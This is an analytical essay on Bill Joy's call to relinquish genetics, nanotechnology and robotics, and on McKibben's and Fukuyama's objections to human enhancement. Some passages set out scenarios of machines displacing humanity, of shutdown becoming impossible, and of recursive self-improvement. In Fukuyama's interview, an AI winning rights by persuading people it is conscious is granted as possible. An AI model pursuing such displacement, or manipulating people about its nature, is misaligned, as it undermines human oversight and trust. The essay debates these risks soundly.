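# Bill Joy, Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama on giving up superhuman technology

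## What is relinquishment, and why did Bill Joy call for it?

Relinquishment is a decision to limit the development of a technology because it is too dangerous to have. The computer scientist Bill Joy gave the word this sense in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of the magazine Wired. He wanted to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which goes further than banning a product or a weapon because it would stop some research before it led to either.

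Joy was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had cofounded, and had earlier developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Later readers often group him with two other American writers. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, published *Enough* in 2003. He argued mainly against germline engineering, which makes genetic changes to eggs, sperm or embryos that descendants inherit (somatic therapy changes only the patient). In 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist, published *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002 and a short attack on transhumanism in 2004. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, usually through enhancement, which uses medicine or technology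 to raise abilities above the normal range instead of treating disease. Fukuyama feared that enhancement would lead to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far outside the present human range. He thought this would endanger what he calls Factor X, the set of human traits that he believed gives people equal dignity and rights. The three disagree about both the danger and the remedy, and only Joy adopted "relinquishment" as his term.

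They were responding to visions that came largely from technologists. Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that people would merge with their machines and become nearly immortal. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to succeed humans altogether. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the atomic level, and molecular machines called "assemblers" that could make almost any product for next to nothing.

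### How the argument runs

Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he sat in a hotel bar while Kurzweil argued with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil thought humans would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy's case does not depend on who was right, since a machine can displace people whether or not it is conscious. A year later he presented a brief first version of his worries to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000).

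The full essay concerns three fields that Joy abbreviates as GNR: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with machine intelligence counted under robotics. All three involve self-replication, the ability of an organism or machine to copy itself. A bomb does its damage once, but engineered microbes can multiply after a single release until nobody can recall them, and so could molecular machines that build more of themselves from whatever they find. Joy knew runaway copying well from 25 years of work on computer networks. He thought the worst it did there was disable a machine or a service, whereas in the new fields the copies would be loose in the physical world.

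Joy then asks who could do such a thing. At least for a time, nuclear weapons required scarce raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. GNR, Joy claims, needs neither big facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. This claim explains the strangest part of his remedy, which is to control knowledge itself. If knowledge is the only scarce ingredient, control has to come early, because anyone can copy an idea without mining or refining anything.

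Of the three fields, the claim fits genetics best. It fits AI only in part, because the leading models are built in very large data centers full of expensive chips, which a lone individual doesn't have, but a finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

Commerce makes genetics, nanotechnology and robotics harder to stop. Governments built the weapons of the 20th century in their own laboratories, whereas companies develop these technologies for customers and under competitive pressure. Each step is sensible by itself, and Joy remarks that nobody makes a profit by publicizing the dangers.

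Joy's argument about dependence came from a passage in Kurzweil's book about a future run by machines. Readers learn only on turning the page that its author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but still found some merit in the passage. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. People let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better, without choosing to hand over power or having it seized from them. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite keeps control instead, everyone else is superfluous and survives only if the elite allows it.

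Joy took this to his friend Danny Hillis, who had cofounded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is a weak rebuttal, since Kaczynski's trap also closes gradually. Hillis later came to share some of the worry. Speaking with Joy in Scientific American's *The Coming Entanglement*, he recalled predicting that the Y2K computer bug would do no harm. He said that people could still work out how the systems fitted together then, but that they no longer can.

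Joy considers two ways to escape the danger and rejects both. One is to leave Earth and spread through the galaxy using von Neumann probes, which travel between star systems and copy themselves, and so are another self-replicating technology. Joy asks who would be responsible for the great majority left behind, and he expects the colonists to take their problems with them. The other is to build shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy replies that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He says only that robotics and genetic engineering are too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that developing the shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat. This is the weakest part of the essay, because he offers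 almost no support for it. Vaccines are shields against replicators, for example, and the smallpox vaccine was never as dangerous as smallpox.

Joy calls relinquishment "the only realistic alternative I see". He is encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but concedes that verifying relinquishment would be difficult. He also doubts that near immortality is a utopia worth the risk. He does not oppose technology in general, and thinks golden rice, which engineers modified to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing if its makers take proper care. But he never specifies which research should stop. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

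### Accident, attack and replacement

Joy tends to run three dangers together, and they rest on different parts of his argument.

Self-replication alone makes a disastrous accident possible. The best-known example is "gray goo", from Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. A laboratory mistake would be enough to start it.

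Malicious use depends on accessible knowledge as well. Joy's example is Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family with a disease that kills selectively. An attacker who can aim a weapon at one region or one genetically distinct group need not be suicidal. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy remarks that a nation, a company, a group or one person could cause disaster, with good or bad intent.

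Machines could replace people even if no one misused them or made a mistake. Moravec compares this to the rise of the Panama isthmus, after which North American placental mammals wiped out nearly all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space would drive prices beyond human reach. But he thought the market would not be completely free, and that taxes on the robots might support people for a long while. Joy thinks people could also be replaced more quietly if they downloaded their minds into machines, as Kurzweil hopes, because he doubts that the result would still be human.

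Not publishing a pathogen's gene sequence makes an attack harder, but it does nothing to stop machines from replacing people, because large firms develop those machines openly and their customers like them.

### The odds and the dates

Joy cites two estimates of the overall risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy reports no calculation behind either number, gives no time period and doesn't break the risk down by technology, so a reader cannot tell how much of Leslie's 30 percent comes from GNR. Both figures also leave out disasters short of extinction, whereas the current term, "existential catastrophe", includes any event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future.

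In a note, Joy adds that Leslie's figure rises if one accepts Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. If humankind went on to colonize the galaxy, people alive now would be among the very earliest humans ever to live. That would be surprising, which is some reason to expect a shorter future. But in the lines Joy quotes, Leslie writes that the argument can only revise an existing risk estimate, not produce one. Joy also discusses the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. That calculation was based on physics, and nobody had an equivalent for GNR. Joy falls back on the claim that extinction need only be a "possible" outcome to call for great caution, but a great many technologies would meet that test.

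Joy expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months for 30 years. He thought this power would make an intelligent robot possible by then, and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

With four years to go, the intelligence is arriving on schedule, but there is still no robot species, since no robot builds others from raw materials without human help. The notice for a November 2026 talk by Christopher Ong on research inside OpenAI, carried on Stanford HAI's *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, describes a year of rapid improvement on benchmarks of autonomous research. According to the notice, models may now be able to automate parts of AI research and development itself. The lack of such robots may matter less than Joy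 supposed. A program that can do research needs only computers to multiply, not a body, so his view that copying on networks is the harmless kind now looks mistaken.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected at the time that faster chips would not make machines smarter. Speed alone did not, but the learning methods that did make them smarter need enormous amounts of computation, so Joy's view of hardware has held up better than the objection. Another of Dertouzos's objections, which the Foresight Institute quotes in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, has lasted longer. He argued that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly judge an invention in advance. Joy's best answer is probably that he wants to rule out catastrophe, which takes less foresight than weighing every harm and benefit.

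Joy's predictions about nanotechnology, by contrast, have not come true. He expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, to become enormously lucrative before 2010, and he called the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years." That period ended in 2020, and nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Gray goo, probably the accident people remember best from the essay, would require one. Joy had doubted nanotechnology for years after talking to physicists, until the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him in the summer of 1999 that molecular electronics had become practical.

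### Did Joy leave society out?

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) and at greater length in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accepted that the dangers deserved serious thought, but accused Joy of tunnel vision for extrapolating from the technology alone and leaving out the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that redirect it. They said futurists like to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

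Brown and Duguid's favorite precedent was nuclear power. In 1940 a Caltech physicist, R. M. Langer, predicted uranium power in the home and a car engine the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, they report, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country had only about 100, partly because of protesters, regulators and frightened neighbors. Genetically modified food was also faltering barely a year after it had looked unstoppable. Consumers were boycotting it, and Monsanto's research on sterile seeds had been suspended. Brown and Duguid also cited Thomas Malthus, who expected population to grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew sixfold and food kept pace. They argued that warnings like his can be "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because society acts in response to them.

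Brown and Duguid also argued that self-replication depends on the surroundings. An invasive seaweed spreads where it finds a suitable niche and no predators, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Artificial replicators would start out weak and need controlled surroundings, so people could contain them by controlling those surroundings. This is a good reply to fears of gray goo. It is less reassuring about an engineered pathogen, whose niche is the human population, though Brown and Duguid point out that human hosts, unlike seaweeds, can organize.

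The reply has held up unevenly. Brown and Duguid were right that practical nanotechnology devices were still on the drawing board, although the obstacles were more technical than social. They identified a real setback for food biotech but exaggerated it, quoting a supporter who pronounced the field dead. Farmers still grow engineered soybeans and corn on a very large scale. They were plainly wrong about machines. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from the learning, language or common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported a poll of experts at a robotics conference at MIT, who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Their confidence that society had plenty of time rested on those judgments.

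Brown and Duguid's central claim is that a society warned about a dangerous technology will find ways to slow it down. AI is the closest thing to a test of that claim so far. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Axios reports in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) that the pause "was largely ignored". In October 2025 many of the same people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. In a poll of 2,000 American adults released with the call, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. Models have kept improving despite the warnings and this public support. Brown and Duguid could fairly reply that nuclear power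 took decades to slow down, and that it slowed in large part because of accidents. But Joy feared that a replicating technology might not leave society a chance to respond after a first accident.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defends a position similar to theirs in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He treats AI as a normal technology "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Joy's argument concerns such a discontinuity. He warned that the decisive breakthrough could come suddenly, which might happen if AI research were automated.

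### What Joy said afterwards

Joy has stood by the essay but has been less sure how to carry it out. In December 2003, shortly after leaving Sun, he told Wired in Reiss's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), "I stand by everything I wrote." He had by then drafted two books. He set aside one, a wake-up call, because people no longer needed it, and held back the other because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions. He admitted that the essay would have been less striking if it had included a set of solutions. He wanted scientists to police themselves, with something like a Hippocratic oath, and international organizations to promote ethical conduct, rather than have the government run things. He said it would take a "catastrophe" to get scientists to accept being told what to do.

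By February 2006, when Joy gave the TED talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (2006), he had abandoned the book and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. He spoke enthusiastically about cheap computers for education and about carbon nanotubes, now presenting nanotechnology as a source of better materials. The blogger Nikola Danaylov found him more even-handed, and in *Bill Joy At TED* (2010) called him "something of a cautiously optimistic agnostic".

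The transcript supports that only in part. Joy says these innovations do not solve the problem he raised in Wired, because more technology gives still more power to the few who would abuse it. He still wants to "limit access to certain information". His example is the genome of the 1918 flu virus, whose publication he and Kurzweil had jointly called dangerous in the New York Times. He makes the same case in the interview *How much do we need to know?*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, adding that such limits would do little harm to innovation. This is still a kind of relinquishment, but a narrower one that withholds dangerous details and lets the rest of the field continue.

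His view of defense did change. In 2000 he had dismissed shields, but in 2006 he called for "sensible defense", and his firm had just raised $200 million for work on pandemics and biodefense, including vaccines, antiviral drugs and rapid tests. He had also come to favor using markets to manage risk. Companies whose work could end in catastrophe would have to insure against it, and a drug maker would have to convince an actuary instead of a regulator. That might work for a bad drug, but the dangers in the essay included the destruction of the biosphere, which no insurer could cover. Joy had himself cited a similar point there, in a note on nanotechnology, that no developer could ever bear that cost.

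Joy's recent talk at Berkeley looks back over computing from 1975 to 2025. In the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation posted as *Laude × CSGE*, he promises "some thoughts on managing technology" and on the future of AI computing. EdTech Türkiye's *Bill Joy's Vision*, a secondhand summary, says he discusses how to minimize risks and stresses public participation in decisions about technology. Neither text uses the word relinquishment, and it is unclear whether Joy still urges it.

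## Why did McKibben and Fukuyama oppose remaking human beings, even safely?

Joy feared technologies that would kill people or replace them. McKibben and Fukuyama worried about technology that works as advertised, kills nobody and satisfies the people who use it.

Fukuyama thought Joy had picked the easier problem. In the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, he writes that threats like runaway nanotechnology are the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious, and people take precautions against a machine that is likely to kill them. He was more troubled by Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which everyone is healthy and content and the rulers breed people into castes. McKibben told Salon, in *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), that the practical dangers of germline engineering, and even the dangers to democracy, saddened him less than its effect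 on identity and meaning.

### The runner at mile 23

McKibben opens *Enough* with a marathon he ran in Ottawa at 41. In the extract that the Guardian printed as *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy* (2003), he says he had trained for months to finish in three hours and 20 minutes, which would qualify him for the Boston marathon. By about mile 23 he had kept up a pace of seven and a half minutes a mile, fast enough to finish with about three minutes to spare. But training alone would not get him to the finish, and the race became more mental than physical.

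He then imagines that his parents had altered his body to make him faster. He writes, in a passage Talbott quotes in *Me and My Double Helixes* (2003), that this would have "robbed running of precisely the meaning I draw from it". He values the run because he might have failed, and because the effort was his own.

This is unconvincing as a claim about speed. A faster runner sets a faster goal, and mile 23 hurts just as much. Ronald Bailey made the same point about rock climbers in *Enough Already*, his review of the book for the libertarian magazine Reason. He argued that ropes and pitons don't spoil a climb, and that a climber with enhanced strength would still find challenging cliffs.

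McKibben's argument is stronger when the engineering changes a person's will as well as their body. In *Design-A-Kid* (2003), an essay for The Christian Century, he imagines people designed to be athletic who never question themselves at mile 23 of a marathon, because nothing pulls them in other directions. They might win more races, but they would have nothing in themselves to overcome. He applies the same argument to faith. Gregory Stock, who ran a program on medicine and technology at UCLA and championed germline engineering, had suggested that devout parents might want children who were even more religious. McKibben asks whether such a child would be obeying God or the proteins in his brain.

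A further harm is that the child could not tell which feelings and thoughts were her own. In an excerpt from *Enough* on McKibben's website, a girl of sixteen is happy without knowing why, and cannot tell whether she is falling in love or whether an artificial chromosome is making her produce more serotonin, a chemical that affects mood. If her parents also raised her intelligence, she can't be sure that even the question is hers. Chessa (2004), reviewing *Enough* for the Journal of Medical Ethics, adds that such a child could take no pride in good grades but might feel guiltier about bad ones, because her parents had paid for the aptitude and only the effort was missing.

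### Designed genes and random ones

Stephen Talbott, who edited a newsletter on technology and responsibility, also expected genetic engineering to be a disaster, but he thought McKibben's argument was self-defeating, because if an inserted gene turns a child into an automaton, so does the gene she would have had otherwise. Chessa agrees. A gifted pianist with ordinary parents can wonder whether she owes her talent to her genes, and people don't seem to suffer much from that thought.

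This refutes McKibben's talk of robots, but he has a better reply, which is about power. In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, an exchange with Bailey, he argues that no individual has ever tried to exercise as much power over another as parents who design a child's genes would. Children grow up partly by reacting against what their parents wanted, but "no one can rebel against the proteins their cells produce." Nobody intended anything by a random gene, and people care in other situations about whether something was intended. For example, a woman who learned that her parents had secretly arranged the chance meeting that led to her marriage would have reason to be upset, even if the marriage was happy. Chessa complains that McKibben never works the point out systematically. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas came closer to doing so in *The Future of Human Nature*.

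Bailey answers that nobody consents to their genes anyway, so parents should ask whether a reasonable person would consent to a given trait. He thinks a child would happily accept 20 extra IQ points, or a guarantee against colon cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Someone with engineered perfect pitch could still ignore music. In his view, enhancement widens choice because a healthy and clever person can do more.

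That is convincing for protection against disease, and fairly convincing for general abilities. It doesn't cover Stock's devout child, whose parents want to narrow what he will choose. Bailey's standard would presumably rule that out. But he also insists that no government agency should ever control genetic engineering, so nobody could enforce the standard on the parents most likely to break it.

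Much of the disagreement depends on how strongly genes shape people. Bailey notes that identical twins correlate only 60 to 70 percent on traits such as intelligence and personality. McKibben replies in the book that half or more of the variability in intelligence comes from heredity. If Bailey is right that a gene for music leaves the child free, the gene also does less than the parents hoped.

### The upgrade race

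McKibben expected parents to lose their freedom too. Once other children were being made smarter, a couple who refused the upgrade would be holding their own child back. Gessert, reviewing the book for Leonardo, describes an "arms race" in which refusing comes to look like neglect. The upgrades would keep improving, so younger children would soon outclass each engineered child. The novelist Margaret Atwood, in The New York Review of Books, compared the outclassed children to last year's car model.

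Bailey replies that people who dislike enhancement can decline it, and that cheap enhancements would reduce inequality by giving everyone genes that some children already get by luck. Who is right depends on the trait. Height is useful largely in comparison with other people's, so if everyone paid to be four inches taller, nobody would gain much. Resistance to infection is useful no matter how many others have it, and it also protects the people nearby. Intelligence is useful in both ways, which may be why people keep arguing about it.

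The choice would also bind people not yet born, because descendants inherit germline changes. Some researchers imagined adding switches so that a grown child could turn the new genes off, but McKibben quotes the biologist Leroy Hood, who said that not all changes to complicated traits could be made reversible. A descendant with better technology could in principle undo an ancestor's edit. McKibben doubts that she would want to, since people designed for speed would choose more speed for their own children. This is speculative, but a change that also alters what people want would be unusually hard to reverse.

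### Where McKibben and Fukuyama draw the line

McKibben accepts somatic gene therapy for people who are already ill and screening embryos for serious diseases, so that a couple who carry cystic fibrosis can implant an embryo without it. He rejects changing the embryo itself, even to lower a child's risk of diabetes, and calls such changes "the double black diamond ski slope of all slippery slopes."

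Whether Fukuyama accepted a genetic change depended on its purpose. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a talk about his book of the same title, he counted replacing the genes for cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease among the clearly therapeutic uses, while recognizing that descendants would inherit the change. He wanted to steer the technology toward therapy and away from redesigning people. He might therefore approve of a couple removing the Huntington's gene from their family for good, whereas McKibben would tell them to screen their embryos.

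McKibben's line is easier to enforce, but it fits his argument only loosely. A child whose parents spared her from diabetes has lost nothing that makes running meaningful. A permanent somatic treatment that made a toddler pious would raise every worry he has, even though no descendant would inherit it. Parents who screen embryos are also making choices about their children, and Chessa reports that McKibben admits the line between screening out disease and screening out merely less-than-ideal traits is murky.

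### Fukuyama's chain from human nature to democracy

Fukuyama was more worried about politics than about the inner life of the child. His argument starts from human nature, which he defines as the behavior and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than the environment. Following Aristotle, he holds that nobody can say what people are owed without knowing what they naturally desire and need. Human nature gives people Factor X, which, according to The Christian Century, consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Because people share Factor X, they have equal rights despite their differences in looks, skin color and intelligence. Liberal democracy is government based on those equal rights. If technology changes human nature, every later step in this argument is in doubt.

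Fukuyama treats human equality as a fact that people discovered. Near the end of his life, Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favored few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama argues that women and black Americans gained political rights as others came to see that they were not naturally inferior. Genetic enhancement could make Jefferson's observation false, most likely because rich parents would buy advantages that their children would then pass on.

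Fukuyama also thought that human nature protects democracy by resisting its rivals. He had argued in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) that liberal democracy had outlasted the alternatives, partly, he thought, because communist states demanded altruism toward mankind in general and people went on favoring their families. Labor camps and propaganda were too crude to change that, but drugs or genes that act directly on the brain might succeed. This kind of control would not require a dictator. In his talk he pointed to Ritalin, which well-meaning parents and teachers give to restless children. He thought it came about as close to social control as he could imagine.

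Critics objected most to Fukuyama's account of Factor X. Daniel Tobey, a law graduate who also wanted to prohibit enhancement, wrote in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement* that Fukuyama had "reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons". Tobey thought the boundary around the human species was a poor foundation for the argument and that the real loss would be meaning, a view closer to McKibben's. One difficulty with Factor X is that the traits it combines come in degrees. Babies have no language, and people with advanced dementia can lose most of their reasoning. If rights depend on having all the traits, these people have fewer rights, and if they have full rights, something other than Factor X must support them.

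Fukuyama accepts part of this. In the podcaster Joseph Walker's interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he observes that someone with severe Alzheimer's already lacks some of a younger adult's rights, such as driving. But driving is a permission that depends on ability. Fukuyama needs to explain a different kind of equality, that the patient's life counts as much as anyone else's, which few people would deny.

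### The "most dangerous idea"

In 2004 the magazine Foreign Policy asked eight writers which idea would most threaten the welfare of humanity if people embraced it. Fukuyama chose transhumanism. The other answers included spreading democracy and hating America, so the label "most dangerous idea" comes partly from the magazine's question. His essay, *Transhumanism* (2004), is two pages long and makes three arguments.

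Fukuyama writes that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism. Liberal societies assume a shared human essence, which transhumanists propose to modify. He asks what rights enhanced people would claim, and what rights would remain for those left behind, especially in poor countries. He also argues that good and bad traits are connected. People who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, so changing one trait changes others in ways that nobody can predict. He thinks society will adopt transhumanism gradually, as people "nibble" at attractive offers without noticing the moral harm.

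Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher then at Oxford, replied to Fukuyama within months in *Transhumanism* (2004). He argued that enhancement need not threaten equal rights, whichever of two things Fukuyama meant by "essence". If he meant the detailed makeup of present human beings, losing some of it should not take away anyone's rights. It would be wrong, for example, to deny moral status to a visitor from space who had consciousness and moral agency just because she wasn't human. If he meant the capacity for moral agency, better memory and a longer healthy life don't remove it. People already differ in ability but are equal under the law, and Bostrom saw no reason why enhanced people should not be equal too. His *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argued that human and posthuman dignity are compatible.

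This seems right as moral philosophy, and Fukuyama has no good moral reply to it. His political reply is better. Bostrom shows how people of very different abilities ought to treat one another, but not how they would. Fukuyama told Walker that in the Middle Ages poor nutrition left common people shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats, and that these differences reinforced the belief in rule by class.

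Bailey replied in Reason's *Transhumanism* that political equality had never rested on biology. Slavery and tyranny were common when everyone was unenhanced, he argued, and liberal institutions, not similar genes, brought them under control. His history shows that biological similarity does not guarantee equal rights, but it leaves open whether equal rights would survive without that similarity, because every society so far has had it.

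The claim about interlinked traits is a claim that enhancement would be unsafe, so it does not apply if enhancement has no side effects. It is also too general as a warning. Bailey asks whether suppressing a gene for suicidal depression would make people less human, when most people never become suicidal. Yet Fukuyama has come to rely on the warning. When Walker suggested to him that upgrading everyone at once would be less bad than an uneven transition, since nobody would be left behind, Fukuyama answered that unanticipated consequences were probably one of the most powerful dangers, which brings him closer to Joy than his book suggests.

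His point about small steps explains how people could overlook a harm, but it does not show that the harm exists. Contraception and antibiotics also arrived by tempting steps. Gradual change gives people a chance to notice harm and stop, though less of one if parents feel they can't let their children fall behind.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, or mere attachment to how things are. They would ask someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If she says this would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is about the best possible. She then has to explain why, and if she can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of her opinion.

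She might answer that evolution produced the present level. But evolution favored whatever left more descendants in ancestral conditions, which is not the same as what makes life go well now. She might instead say that any large change is risky, or that the transition would be costly, and Bostrom and Ord accept that these can be good reasons.

They add a second story to deal with those answers. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brains slightly, and a safe gene therapy raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the chemical disappears. If people do nothing, they will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to keep intelligence where it was. Someone who would accept the increase in this story but rejects the same increase today has to point to a relevant difference.

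The test works against Fukuyama's suggestion that human traits form a package best left alone, though he can still say that real therapies are less predictable than the one in the story. It has less force against McKibben, who objects to parents designing a child at all and would also object if they designed a slower runner. But he also says that human beings as they are now are "good enough", and the test does apply to that claim, because he would have to say whether they would have been good enough with slightly worse memories. He could reply that a limit needn't be ideal to give effort its meaning, since he calls his own marathon target arbitrary. That is a good reason to have limits, but it doesn't show that they must stay exactly where they are.

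### Factor X, meaning and AI

Fukuyama had expected biotechnology to matter more than the internet, and he told Walker that the internet had been much more disruptive than he imagined. He still considers biotechnology the more fundamental challenge, because it can change human nature, not just behavior. Walker knew of only three children born from edited embryos, all in China.

When asked whether an AI could have Factor X, Fukuyama first discussed his dog. He said she seemed to dream and have emotions, and he thought she deserved some protection but not the right to vote. A creature can therefore have some of the qualities that make up Factor X, and some of the rights. He thought chatbots already behaved much like people in conversation but lacked consciousness and feeling. He borrowed an example from the writer Robert Wright, in which an engineer programs a robot to pull its hand out of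 a flame without its feeling any pain. Fukuyama therefore rejected behavior as proof of an inner life, and he admitted that he had no idea how anyone would establish that an AI had one.

This is a problem for his theory, because if rights depend on Factor X, and feeling is an essential part of it, nobody can tell whether a machine that talks and reasons well is entitled to them. Fukuyama answered "Well, yeah, maybe" when Walker suggested that a persuasive enough AI could win rights before anyone knew whether it could feel, by convincing people that it was conscious.

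McKibben returned to his argument in October 2026, in *A human environmentalism*. He writes that people "have been defined by our limitations, and our struggles against them", and that AI takes much of the meaning out of being human by removing those limits. His main example, a deliberately trivial one, is chatbots producing imitation New Yorker cartoons, complete with the signatures of real cartoonists. He had worked at the magazine and knew many of the artists, but the theft mattered less to him than AI taking over a small and delightful human activity. He sees no use in an AI that offers to write more letters for him, because "the point is the doing."

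Germline engineering would change the runner, whereas AI leaves a cartoonist's abilities and wish to draw unchanged, and she can still be sure that the drawing is hers. Cars did not spoil marathons, and people still play chess against each other although computers play it far better. But she may lose her living and her readers, and younger people may lose a reason to learn to draw.

McKibben's other example, a joint letter by leading mathematicians, shows this better. They write that years of training have served to develop understanding and new questions as well as answers. When an AI system supplies the answers, the training loses part of its purpose, and fewer people may come to understand the subject. That harm is more definite than a loss of meaning, and universities could address it, for instance by rewarding explanation more than results.

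McKibben has also changed the order of his reasons. In 2003 he ranked the loss of meaning above the practical dangers. In 2026 he begins with pollution, lost jobs and the warnings that AI could kill most or all of humanity, and calls these "pretty good reasons to pull the plug". He compares the loss of meaning to the sadness beneath his fear of climate change, and says that sadness was never the main reason to fight climate change.

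## Can a society or the world give up a technology?

Joy, McKibben and Fukuyama all thought people could refuse a technology, but disagreed about who should refuse it. Joy relied on treaties between governments, inspectors who would check companies and laboratories, and scientists themselves. He wanted researchers to take an ethical oath and report forbidden work "even at high personal cost". McKibben wanted the public to decide in advance to stop genetic technology at the point where it began to alter embryos. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama proposed banning reproductive cloning and giving a regulatory agency the power to license or refuse other procedures. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has worked in roughly this way since 1991.

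Fukuyama's remedy is the easiest to defend because it can work even if people sometimes violate it. He pointed out that every country has murders, yet nobody gives up on laws against murder. If someone breaks a cloning ban, one cloned child is born, and the ban can stay in force. With the engineered plague that Joy fears, a single violation might cause the whole catastrophe, so his ban has to be close to perfect. It also covers the activities that are hardest to inspect.

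Joy admitted much of this. He thought the situation in 1945 had been simpler, because military and commercial nuclear work were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have no such division. Inspectors would have to work online as well as in buildings, on an unprecedented scale, and people would lose some privacy. Companies would also need new protection for their trade secrets before they let anyone in. He held that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Nuclear tests are easy to identify, but a laboratory growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like one growing it for a vaccine.

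### Germ weapons

Joy's "shining example of relinquishment" was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons. President Nixon announced it in November 1969, without waiting for any other country to agree. Joy says the Americans saw that such weapons took enormous effort to invent but would then be easy to copy, so developing them would arm terrorists and hostile states. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

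The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its program. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head before emigrating in 1992, estimated that the Soviet program employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Russian government acknowledged the program only in 1992. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped their own program.

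All this was public knowledge when Joy wrote, and it makes the convention a much weaker model. The treaty had no inspectors. Diplomats spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, a year after Joy's essay, partly because inspections might expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies, an obstacle Joy had predicted.

The Soviet Union's cheating is a weaker argument against the American decision to give up germ weapons. The Soviets secretly built a huge arsenal of them, but the United States was arguably no worse off, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country can safely give up a weapon alone if a cheater gains little by keeping it, but nobody can be confident that this is true of superintelligence.

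The Soviet case also bears on Joy's oath, which would be least useful in closed societies, where his system would need it most. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik finally exposed the program to Western governments when he defected to Britain in 1989, so whistleblowing worked after the treaty had failed. But it took some fifteen years, during which thousands of trained biologists kept quiet. Many of them presumably thought they were serving their country.

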